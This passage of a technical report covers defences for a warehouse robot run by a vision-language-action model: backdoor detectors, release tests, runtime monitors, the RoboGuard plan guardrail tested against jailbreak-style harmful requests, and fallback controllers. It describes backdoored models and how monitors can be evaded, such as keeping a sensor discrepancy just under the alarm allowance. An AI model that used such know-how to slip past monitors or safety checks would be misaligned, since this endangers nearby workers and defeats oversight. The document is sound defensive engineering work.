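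For its second signal, the detector also needs a first confirmed backdoor incident on a familiar task before it can choose which layers to watch. With the first signal alone, it caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. When it had learned from harmless runs of every task, it caught all the DropVLA runs and 95.4% of the GoBA runs, with few false alarms. The warehouse has a fixed task list, so the builder can collect harmless runs of every task.

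All these detectors respond only when a trigger is present, so they can't find a dormant backdoor in a file. During acceptance tests, a detector can therefore catch a backdoor only if its trigger appears in front of the cameras. Detectors are mainly useful later, as one of several ways to notice unfamiliar inputs while the robot works. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that other methods, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, get weaker when the attacker plants many triggers instead of one, but they did not test any defence.

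Repairs have a similar limitation. The repair method in *TMT* raised task success in triggered scenes from almost zero to between 92.2 and 95.5%, but it trains on pairs of scenes with and without the trigger, so the builder must already have found the trigger. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids retraining. It finds suspicious parts of each camera image, masks them and reconstructs the image without them. The paper reports that attacks succeed much less often and normal performance holds up. Before using the software near people, a builder would have to show that it never removes a person's hand from the image.

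### What mathematical proofs can cover

Formal verification tries to prove a property for every input in a defined range, including those an attacker might choose, whereas tests examine only some inputs. It works well for small networks with few inputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) names several tools that do this when the inputs are quantities such as position and speed. The tools start with a set of possible states and calculate, step by step, every state that the controller and the machine could reach from it. If no reachable state is dangerous, the property holds for that starting set and the number of steps calculated.

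A very small controller shows the principle. Suppose it sets the robot's speed from the distance *d* to an obstacle, in metres:

*v* = max(0, 0.5 · (*d* − 1)).

Many neural networks consist of large numbers of such max(0, …) units. If *d* is between 2.0 and 2.2 metres, *v* is between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, the distance is *d* − 0.1*v*. A simple tool combines the extremes of *d* and *v* and calculates a range of 1.94 to 2.15 metres. This range is safe to rely on because it contains the true range, 1.95 to 2.14 metres.

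But the calculated range has widened from 20 to 21 centimetres, while the true range has narrowed to 19. The tool did not account for the robot driving faster when the obstacle is farther away. Over hundreds of steps and thousands of units, such errors can grow until the calculated set includes a collision that could never happen, and the proof fails even though the controller is safe. Better tools track more of these relationships or split the starting set into smaller pieces, but both take more computing time.

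This kind of proof is not feasible for a VLA model, for several reasons. The example controller has one input, while a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million. The network may have billions of parameters. The proof would also need an exact description of the image produced by every arrangement of crates, people and lamps. *Action-Guided Reachability* replaces the camera with a learned model that predicts the image from the robot's state, so that the whole loop can be calculated. The proof applies to the real robot only to the extent that the predicted images match the real ones.

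Formal verification requires an exact statement of the property to be proved, even with unlimited computing power. "Keep one metre from the obstacle" can be written as a short inequality when the distance is an input, but "never close the gripper on a hand" has no known exact definition in terms of the pixels a VLA model receives. The builder can therefore formally verify a small component that receives measured distances and speeds, but has to rely on tests for the VLA model.

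### Deciding whether to release the model

The builder sets the release conditions before testing, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to excuse a bad result. The conditions for the example robot might look like this.

| Check | Refuse the model if | Still unknown after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and files | A record or signature is missing, or a file can run code on loading | Whether someone planted a backdoor before signing |
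| Ordinary scenes | Any of 300 trials includes a dangerous movement | Dangers rarer than about 1 in 100 tasks |
| Changed scenes | Any change leads to a dangerous movement, or one that the site can't prevent costs over 10 points of success | Changes that nobody tested |
| Hostile images and words | Any trial includes a dangerous movement | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Backdoor detector | An alarm remains unexplained | Triggers that were absent from the tests |

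Suppose the files are in order, the model passes the 300 ordinary trials, and the hostile inputs and the detector reveal no problems. But turning the main camera by five degrees reduces the success rate from 94% to 71%, because the gripper closes beside the crate. The site can prevent the camera from turning, so the builder fits a rigid mount and places a printed target at the charger. The robot must see the target in the right place before it starts work. The builder then repeats the camera trials with the new mount.

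The model can then go into service in aisles closed to people, using the fixed task list and no free text. The tests don't justify relying on the model alone for work beside people, because they don't rule out 10 dangerous movements a day. Working beside people depends on limits outside the model that work even when the model is wrong.

The builder signs a release record with the hashes of the model files, the approved tasks, the camera positions and the test results. The cloud service sends a robot only the tasks on that record. Any change to the model makes the record invalid until the builder repeats the relevant checks. A month in the closed aisles adds about 30,000 tasks. If none of them includes a dangerous movement, the upper limit on the rate of such movements falls to about one in 10,000 tasks, or one every ten days for the fleet. This limit applies only to aisles without people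 and to scenes that no attacker has arranged.

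## Detecting attacks and errors while the robot works

The example robot runs a model that passed its tests, but it could still make a rare dangerous movement, meet a scene the tests didn't cover or carry a dormant backdoor. A runtime monitor checks for signs of these problems while the robot works. It can examine the traffic between programs, whether the physical sensors agree, the model's inputs and internal signals, or the robot's plan. Each check catches some attacks and errors but misses others, and an alarm helps only if something then slows or stops the robot in time.

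### Watching the message traffic

The simplest traffic monitor counts messages. The example robot's movement messages arrive 20 times a second, so the builder can set an alarm for any second with fewer than 18 or more than 22. This rule catches a crashed program, a flood of messages, or a second program publishing on the same topic. It misses a hijacked program that publishes messages that command dangerous movements at the normal rate.

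Learned monitors use many more measurements. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) describes one for ROS 2 that needs no labelled examples of attacks on ROS 2 itself. Boone and Afghah started with network recordings from a water-tank test rig, with each sample labelled as normal or an attack. Two neural networks learned to convert these recordings and unlabelled ROS 2 recordings into a shared numerical form, so that knowledge about attacks on the tank would carry over. An algorithm then sorted the converted ROS 2 samples into normal and hostile groups.

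The ROS 2 recordings come from ROSPaCe, a public data set recorded over four days on a system for surveying train cars, not on a moving robot. Of its roughly 480 measurements, only five come from ROS and 25 from the operating system. The rest describe network traffic. Its six attacks either probe the system or disrupt its service, and none forges a motor command.

The monitor caught 95.4% of the attack samples and classified 87.9% of all samples correctly. These figures obscure a high false-alarm rate because 78% of the samples in ROSPaCe are attacks. In 100 samples with that mix, the monitor would make about 12 errors. About four would be missed attacks, so the other eight would be false alarms among the 22 normal samples. The reported precision suggests that the test data contained slightly fewer attacks, but even then about a third of the normal samples raised false alarms.

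The method with the highest accuracy in the comparison reached an accuracy of 94.67%, a precision of 94.67% and a detection rate of 100%. A monitor that labelled every sample an attack would get the same figures on data with 94.67% attacks, so they are no evidence that the method can recognise any normal traffic.

In a warehouse, nearly all traffic is normal. Suppose one sample in 10,000 belongs to an attack. If the monitor catches 95.4% of attacks and flags a third of normal samples, only about one alarm in 3,500 is genuine.

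Boone and Afghah also cite an experiment with simulated floods of ROS 2 messages, in which a detector trained on labelled attacks was 97% accurate and one trained without labels was 64% accurate. Labels help with known attacks, but a builder can't collect examples of an attack nobody has thought of. For the example robot, the counting rule is a better starting point than a learned monitor because a technician can understand every alarm the rule raises.

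A monitor can also disturb the system it measures. *ros2probe* (2026) points out that a monitor that joins DDS as an ordinary participant adds discovery traffic before it reads any messages. Its processor and memory use then grows with the message rate and can overload a small computer. The paper proposes selecting the relevant packets in the operating system's kernel instead. If the messages are encrypted, however, an outside observer can measure little more than their size and timing. The example robot's monitor must read images and proposed movements, so it joins as a participant, and the builder includes it when measuring the robot's delays.

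### Comparing sensors that should agree

A traffic monitor can't catch the authentic but false messages that Shen and colleagues demonstrated, so the builder needs a second sensor to check the robot's reports.

The example robot calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels. The builder adds an optical sensor under the base, which tracks the floor much as a computer mouse tracks a desk, and wires it directly to the motor computer. Ten times a second, a small program on that computer calculates the difference *d* between the two speeds, in metres per second, and updates a running total *S*:

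*S*_new = max(0, *S*_old + |*d*| − 0.05).

The 0.05 is an allowance for ordinary measurement error, and the maximum keeps the total from falling below zero. The program raises an alarm when *S* reaches 0.30.

Suppose the wheel sensor starts reporting speeds that are 0.11 metres per second too low. Each reading adds 0.06 to the total, which reaches 0.30 and triggers the alarm after five readings, or half a second. By then, the robot's position estimate is wrong by 5.5 centimetres. A larger error triggers the alarm sooner. If the sensor slips on its shaft and reports zero while the robot rolls at 0.5 metres per second, the first reading adds 0.45, which is enough to trigger it. A brief skid that causes one difference of 0.20 adds only 0.15, and three readings without any difference bring the total back to zero.

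A steady difference of 0.05 never raises the alarm, because each reading adds nothing. But after a minute, the estimated position is wrong by 3 metres, which could put the robot in the wrong aisle. An attacker who knows the allowance can keep the difference at 0.05 indefinitely.

Lowering the allowance to 0.02 would reduce the hidden error to 1.2 metres per minute. But if the two sensors differ by 0.03 on average, the total would grow by about 0.01 per reading and cause a false alarm roughly every three seconds. A better remedy is to compare positions as well as speeds. The builder can put markers on the floor every 15 metres and have the robot compare its estimated position with each marker's known position as it passes. At full speed it passes a marker every ten seconds, so a steady difference of 0.05 can move the estimate by only half a metre between markers.

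Comparing the two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong or whether the robot's movement is safe. If the model drives the robot towards a person at 1.5 metres per second, both sensors will correctly report that speed.

The allowance and threshold in this example are illustrative, so the builder has to set them from recordings of the actual robot on the warehouse floor.

### Reading the model's inputs and internal signals

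A monitor has to examine the model's inputs or the numbers inside its neural network to detect that the model has mistaken a glove for the edge of a crate, because speed sensors can't reveal this. Many such monitors, like most of the backdoor detectors, raise an alarm when something unfamiliar appears. This works poorly for a robot that often meets new things, because harmless ones, such as a crate in a new colour, also trigger the alarm.

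*SAFE* (2025) tested two detectors of unfamiliar inputs, RND and LogpZO, in versions that also learned from failed runs. It measured them by ROC-AUC, the percentage of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. In simulation, RND averaged 74.6 on tasks it had trained on and 66.0 on new ones, while LogpZO averaged 79.7 and 71.0.

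The study's own detector, also called SAFE, tries to recognise a coming task failure instead of an unfamiliar scene. It reads the internal values *e* from the last layer of the VLA model, just before the model turns them into movements. A much smaller network *g*, with only two layers, reduces these values to a single number at each step, and a function σ converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. The failure score at time *t* is the sum so far:

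*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)).

The score should grow faster in a failing run. To train the small network, the researchers only had to label each whole run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong.

The alarm threshold changes during the run because the sum grows even in successful runs. The researchers calculated the average score μₜ of successful runs at each moment and added a margin *h*ₜ, chosen so that no more than a share α of successful runs should ever cross the threshold μₜ + *h*ₜ. With α = 0.1, at most one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm. This limit holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On new tasks, SAFE exceeded the limit in three of five sets of tests.

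SAFE scored 78.0 on new tasks in simulation, against 73.9 for the best other method on average. It added less than a millisecond of computing time. Some of the other methods generate ten possible movement sequences and measure how much they differ. This took π0 1.52 times as long as generating one sequence, and took a related model, π0-FAST, 2.21 times as long.

The results on a physical robot were much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a Franka arm, and no method scored above 64 on tasks held out from training. They suggest that the failures on the real arm were too varied to produce one recognisable pattern. In the failures they illustrate, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is soon enough to call a technician, but too late to protect someone from a falling object.

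In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) retested SAFE on a Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting poses. They also built an improved version, SAFECAST, by adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

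| Method | Robot running π0 | Robot running π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both models, but with π0 an alarm that always rings still scored higher. Such an alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and the bottom row implies that about 58% and 62% of the test runs failed. In a warehouse where 5% of runs fail, the same alarm would score just under 0.10. SAFECAST may therefore still be useful with π0. To judge whether a monitor is usable, a builder needs two separate figures, the share of failures it catches and the number of false alarms per hour.

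The experiments also suggest a way to prepare a detector when few real runs are available. When Rajaprakash and colleagues trained one in simulation and used real runs only to set its threshold, it worked better than one trained on their small set of real runs. They warn that a detector may still perform worse under changes that the added runs don't cover, and that their method doesn't restore the formal limit on false alarms.

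These detectors predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether someone will get hurt. As in the acceptance tests, the builder can count a delivery as a failure if the robot touches someone on the way. But the detector needs enough examples of such runs to learn from, so the builder has to stage close encounters with dummies. *RoboMonitor* (2026) aims to train monitors with fewer labels, which would reduce this work. A correct alarm can still be useless, for example if nobody could have stopped the robot from dropping the crate. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore proposes to evaluate monitors by whether their alarms are worth acting on.

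### Checking the plan against written rules

If an attacker steals the supervisor's password and sends the robot to wait in front of a fire exit, the message traffic is normal, the sensor readings agree and the model performs a familiar task well. To detect this attack, a monitor has to compare the robot's plan with the rules of the site.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, RoboGuard, for robots whose plans come from a language model. The designer writes safety rules in ordinary language, and the robot maintains a map of places, objects and people. A separate language model uses the map to translate each rule into a formal condition. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to influence the translation. A conventional program then checks the plan against all the conditions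 and, if the plan breaks any, replaces it with a safe alternative.

Suppose the warehouse has a rule against blocking emergency exits, and the map shows an exit in region 7. The condition would be

G ¬goto(region 7),

where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". A plan to drive to region 2 and then to region 7 fails at its second step. With *n* rules, the plan must satisfy all the conditions φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ together.

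Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional program always returns a plan that satisfies the conditions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the conditions are correct, because the language model that writes them can omit one or get one wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon.

The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an exit, driving into a person and knocking a shelf onto someone. The team wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in three kinds of simulated surroundings, giving 210 trials for each type of attack. With the most effective attack prepared in advance, the robot accepted unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attack software could adapt its requests using RoboGuard's internal data and the map.

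The team then tested RoboGuard on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, using 35 harmful requests. The prepared attack produced unsafe plans every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot still accepted all ten harmless tasks. By the calculation used for the model's acceptance tests, RoboGuard could still allow unsafe plans in up to about 8% of such attacks and wrongly refuse up to about 26% of harmless tasks. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 35 requests were five versions of each of the seven behaviours.

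RoboGuard's language model writes out its reasoning before it states the conditions. Without this step, the rate of unsafe plans in a simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, so a builder shouldn't remove the reasoning to save time. Each check takes one query and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The example robot can run this check once per task, but not for each of its 20 movements a second.

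The physical test also showed how much RoboGuard depends on its map. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard created a condition that prevented the collision. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have created that condition.

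On the example robot, this kind of monitor can check the task, the destination and the route, but not the arm's movements. The language model in these experiments chose from named actions such as "goto", whereas a VLA model generates joint movements. The monitor would not flag a plan to bring the blue crate to the packing table, even if the gripper were about to close on someone's hand, because the plan itself breaks no rule.

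Rules that check one plan at a time can also miss a danger that builds up slowly. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe this problem in conversational systems, where fixed rules stop obvious violations but may miss a gradual drift into bad behaviour. In the warehouse, if each of the 20 robots is allowed to wait in the same corridor, together they could block it. The rule therefore has to limit how many robots are in the corridor as well as where each one can go. Adding more learned checkers is less attractive because, as Ramnauth and colleagues note, each makes its own errors and many layers can add delay.

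### How many false alarms a robot can tolerate

Sabouri proposes that monitors on four-legged robots should detect an attack within 250 milliseconds, which is half a step cycle at two cycles per second. They should also catch over 90% of attacks on control signals and keep false alarms below 1%. These figures are proposed targets, not measured results, and only 15 of the survey's sources provide peer-reviewed evidence from four-legged robots.

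A monitor that makes one decision per step cycle, at two cycles a second, makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If its false alarm rate is limited to 1%, up to 72 of those decisions could be false alarms. If each one stopped the robot for 50 seconds, the robot would have no time left to work. Sabouri states the 1% limit for normal terrain transitions, such as stepping from a floor onto stairs, so the figure of 72 assumes that the robot changes terrain all the time or that the monitor makes as many errors on level ground.

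The builder can require two alarms in a row before the robot reacts. If the errors are independent, the probability of two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, which gives about 0.7 false alarms an hour. But the second decision adds half a second, so the monitor can no longer meet the 250-millisecond target. The monitor also becomes less sensitive. If each decision has a 90% chance of detecting an attack, the first two have an 81% chance of both detecting it.

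Errors close together in time are often not independent. For example, sunlight on a wet floor can mislead the monitor for several seconds. If half of all false alarms recur at the next decision, requiring two alarms in a row still leaves about 36 false alarms an hour.

A wheeled robot has more time than a four-legged one because it can stop without falling over. Sabouri estimates that wheeled robots can tolerate false sensor data for more than half a second, while four-legged ones may lose their balance in under 50 milliseconds. But waiting for another decision takes half a second, and at full speed the example robot travels 75 centimetres in that time. The builder might therefore require two alarms in an empty aisle and only one when people are nearby.

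The warehouse also has 20 robots. If each monitor makes two decisions a second over a ten-hour day, the fleet makes 1.44 million decisions a day. Limiting the fleet to one false alarm a day therefore requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.44 million. False alarms are easy to count, because every hour of normal work provides data. If the fleet works for three days without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one a day. Detection rates are much harder to measure, because somebody has to stage the attacks and errors.

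### Giving each monitor its own data

Suppose glare hides a worker's hand from the main camera, and the model moves the arm as if nothing were there. A detector that checks the model's internal values may find nothing unusual, because those values come from the same image. If the robot also builds its map from that camera, the hand will be missing from the map, and the plan monitor will not flag the movement. Because both monitors then depend on the same camera, the lack of an alarm from both is hardly better evidence of safety than the lack of an alarm from one.

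Liu and colleagues describe a related danger in monitors that use a learned model to predict a movement's outcome. If the prediction is confident but wrong, an unsafe movement appears to have passed a safety check. They call this a "predictive safety illusion" and warn that people may trust such predictions too much.

Each monitor therefore needs at least one data source that doesn't depend on what it checks. The table gives possible sources for the example robot.

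| What the monitor checks | Data it would normally use | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Message traffic | Message counts from the main computer | The motor computer's own count of movement lists arriving through the cable |
| Speed | Wheel rotation | The optical floor sensor |
| The model's view of the scene | Camera images and the model's internal values | A distance scanner that covers the space around the arm |
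| The plan | The map that the robot builds | A signed site map with exits and forbidden areas, and a scanner to detect people |

Data used to check another sensor also needs a separate route. If the floor sensor's readings passed through the main computer, an intruder there could change them to match a false wheel speed, and the comparison would miss the attack. The builder therefore wired the sensor to the motor computer, which runs the comparison.

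Not every monitor can run on that computer. SAFE has to run beside the VLA model to read its internal values, and a plan monitor with its own language model is too large for a small motor controller. These monitors can help with model errors and misleading scenes, but not against an intruder with full rights on the main computer.

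## Limiting the robot's actions and bringing it to a safe state

When a monitor on the example robot raises an alarm, the VLA model still controls the robot's movements. Another component has to restrict the model or take over from it, and it has to work even if no alarm is raised or an intruder controls the main computer. Runtime assurance lets a simple, checked component override a complex, unverified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, separates a learned controller's capability from its authority. The model can propose any movement, but it has authority over the motors only while the runtime assurance mechanism allows it.

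### Handing control to a simpler controller

Many of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a thoroughly checked fallback controller, and a rule that determines which one commands the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system overrides the pilot and performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

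On the example robot, the fallback controller brakes the wheels in a straight line and holds the arm still. It doesn't have to do the other controller's job of finding crates and planning routes, so its program is short enough for an engineer to check line by line.

The switching rule is harder to get right, because even a perfect fallback controller is useless if it takes over too late. Suppose the robot is driving at full speed towards a person 30 centimetres away. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. The robot therefore has to switch while its state is still recoverable:

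if the model's next command could take the robot outside *R*, use the fallback controller,

where *R* is the set of recoverable states.

Some fallback controllers are too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that verification. The fallback controller supplies a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe. A checker accepts the main controller's next command only if such a sequence will still be available afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the fallback, but the checker has to predict the machine's motion at every step. If a robot can simply brake, a fixed braking routine is easier to build and trust.

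### How early the example robot must brake

Suppose 0.21 seconds pass between an obstacle coming into range of the robot's distance scanner and the brakes taking hold. The scanner accounts for 0.08 seconds, the wait for the motor computer's next check for up to 0.05, and the brakes for another 0.08. With a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a* of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs

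*v* · *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 1.5 · 0.21 + 1.5²/(2 · 2) ≈ 0.32 + 0.56 = 0.88 metres.

For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, each further 100 milliseconds of checking adds 15 centimetres to the stopping distance. A language model that takes a second to check a plan would add 1.5 metres, so the builder has to keep that check out of the braking loop.

The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. The last column of the table adds the distance a person walks towards the robot in the meantime, at the 1.6 metres per second that safety engineers commonly assume.

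| Robot's speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total | Total with a person approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.56 m | 0.88 m | 2.41 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.25 m | 0.46 m | 1.60 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.06 m | 0.17 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 0.07 m | 0.60 m |

The motor computer can use this table to decide when to hand control to the fallback controller. It switches when the free distance ahead falls to or below the total for the current speed plus a margin for measurement error. It uses the fourth column for shelves, so that the robot can creep up to one to fetch a crate, and the last column for anything that might be a person.

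A switching rule can't prevent a collision if the scanner detects the person too late. If someone steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead and keeps walking, a robot at full speed can't stop in time. The builder therefore caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second near blind corners. The figures also assume a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 1.44 metres to stop from full speed. Braking harder would shorten the distance but could throw the crate out of the gripper, so the builder measures the braking distance with the heaviest crate on the most slippery part of the floor.

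A safety rule that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a wheeled delivery robot with the same top speed. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path. The researchers injected faults into the main controller while a Simplex rule predicted, 20 times a second, whether the fallback controller could still recover. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path.

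The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the real robot still broke the limit in 3 of 129 interventions. At 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 70 centimetres in all 70 interventions, although 70 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of about 4%. A longer look-ahead also makes the fallback controller take over earlier, which interrupts the main controller more. The rule was fast, taking at most 4.13 milliseconds per decision. It also worked with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the largest reported deviation was 41 centimetres.

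The builder also has to decide when the model may resume control. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. In a warehouse, a technician would have to be called every time a passer-by triggered the fallback. Jäger and colleagues return control to the model once the robot is well inside the recoverable region. The gap between this threshold and the one that triggers the fallback prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

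The example robot uses a similar rule after an ordinary encounter with a person, resuming once the path has been clear for two seconds. If a disagreement between sensors or a suspected intruder caused the stop, the robot stays stopped until a technician has examined it, because a clear path doesn't show that the problem has gone. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller after it has caused a switch. The example robot doesn't do this, because any change to the model would invalidate its release record.

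### Altering a command as little as possible

A full stop is a crude response when the robot is merely approaching a shelf a little too fast. A safety filter instead changes the command just enough to keep it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that gives a number for every state *x* of the robot. The number is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command *u* only if

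d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α · *h*(*x*),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the safety margin would change under that command and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to the model's own, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_model‖². If the model's command already meets the condition, it passes unchanged.

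Suppose the example robot has to stay half a metre from an obstacle at distance *d*. The margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, and it shrinks at the robot's speed *v*. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *d* − 0.5.

At a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter cuts a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1.0 but leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged. Slowing from full speed along this limit requires a deceleration of at most 1.5 metres per second squared, which the brakes can deliver. With α = 2, the robot could drive fast for longer but would then need 3 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The builder also subtracts 0.32 metres from every measured distance to allow for reaction time.

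*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds such a filter to the VLA model π0.5 without retraining it. Depth sensors supply a three-dimensional map of the occupied space, and the software uses it to calculate a smooth function *h* that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the condition to hundreds of points spread over the arm and any object in the gripper. The team tested each method in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles in the way. The table also includes VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm.

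| Method | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The newer filter had a third as many collisions as VLSA, but it didn't complete more tasks safely, because it mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks. That is still an improvement when people are nearby. In one group of tasks, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0% because the model sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, collision avoidance dropped from 91.2% to 76.7%. A builder who protects only the arm would therefore fail to prevent many collisions involving the crate it carries.

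In theory, a filter that covers the whole arm should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the collisions that still occurred to obstacles that the sensors never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's treatment of contact. The filter guarantees safety only with respect to the map. The arm also has to touch the object it picks up, so that object must be left out of the map. In their tests on a real arm, an object detector drew a box around the target and the software cleared that part of the map. If a worker's gloved hand were inside the box, the software might clear it from the map too.

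In a demonstration, the filter kept the real arm clear of clutter and of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered its workspace, but there was no count of failures over many trials. Update speed depended on the map's resolution. A uniform grid of one-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds per update on a desktop graphics card, during which the example robot would travel 39 centimetres. A coarse grid with a fine one around the task reduced the update time to 8.5 milliseconds and the distance travelled to just over one centimetre.

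A filter also needs a plan for the case in which no safe command exists. Suppose a person walks towards the example robot at 1 metre per second. The margin now shrinks at *v* + 1, so the robot has to stop when the person is 1.5 metres away and back up when they come closer. If there is a shelf behind it, the robot can't back up. In such cases, the software in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) carries out the model's original command and records the event. This may be acceptable in a laboratory, but near people the robot should brake instead.

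Agarwal's filter tracks a moving hazard with a camera, but its formula omits the hazard's speed. He presents the drop in collisions as a measurement, not a guarantee. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. With so few episodes, the true rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

Near the boundary, small changes in the measurements can also switch a filter's correction on and off many times a second, and Jäger and colleagues warn that this chattering wears out motors. The example robot uses both a filter and a braking rule. A filter for the whole arm needs a graphics processor, so it runs on the main computer, where it prevents most collisions caused by model errors. The braking rule runs on the motor computer and still works if an intruder has switched the filter off.

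### A proposal to check every model output in the middleware

A safe command can become dangerous if it arrives late. Lee and colleagues describe a steering command that passes a barrier filter even though the model took too long to compute it. The filter checks only the movement, the scheduler registers only a late task, and the network carries only a large message. None of them triggers the fallback controller, so the robot steers for a situation that has passed.

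The proposed remedy is for the middleware to enforce three mechanisms together. "Projection" checks each model output before publication and can admit it, drop it or replace it with the last admitted value. "Isolation" reserves computing time and network capacity for the model, so a slow computation can't delay other programs. "Transfer" hands control to a verified controller when the checks fail, and returns it to the model only on positive evidence that the model is back within its limits.

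The developer would declare those limits in a short file. The example in the paper allows a forward speed of 0 to 1.5 metres per second, a computing time of 8 milliseconds, messages of up to 4,096 bytes and a delivery time of 2 milliseconds. It also sets a maximum score for unfamiliar inputs and names the fallback program. The middleware would enforce these limits, but someone else would have to establish that they are safe.

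Lee and colleagues argue for this design but report no prototype and no experiment with the three functions combined. They leave open how much delay a check on every message would add and how long a model has to behave well before it regains control. Some of the parts exist separately. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a manager for graphics processors in ROS 2 that cut the delay of critical tasks by up to 91%, but developers have to adapt it by hand to each robot.

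The example figures suit a small, fast model. The fastest VLA model that Xu and colleagues timed on a robot's computer needed 77 milliseconds, so a builder would have to declare a budget about ten times as large and slow the robot accordingly. Anyone who takes over that computer can also reach all three functions, because they are all in the middleware, so the proposal can't be the last line of defence. It could still spare developers from rebuilding the same checks for each robot.

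### Speed limits, stop buttons and motor power

The last line of defence has to work when the main computer has crashed, is overloaded or is under an intruder's control. The example robot therefore has a small safety controller, separate from the main computer and the motor computer, that is wired to the motor drives, the scanner and the stop buttons. The safety controller runs no ROS 2 programs and has no network connection.

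| Safety function | What it does on the example robot | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Stops the wheels or the arm if a separate sensor measures too high a speed | Prevent harm from a slow movement |
| Protective stop | Brakes when the scanner detects something too close | React to objects outside the scanner's view |
| Force limit | Stops the arm when it presses too hard against something | Act before contact |
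| Emergency stop | Brakes when someone presses a red button on the robot | Help someone who can't reach it |
| Safe removal of motor power | Blocks the electrical signals that let a motor produce force | Slow a rolling base or hold up a load |

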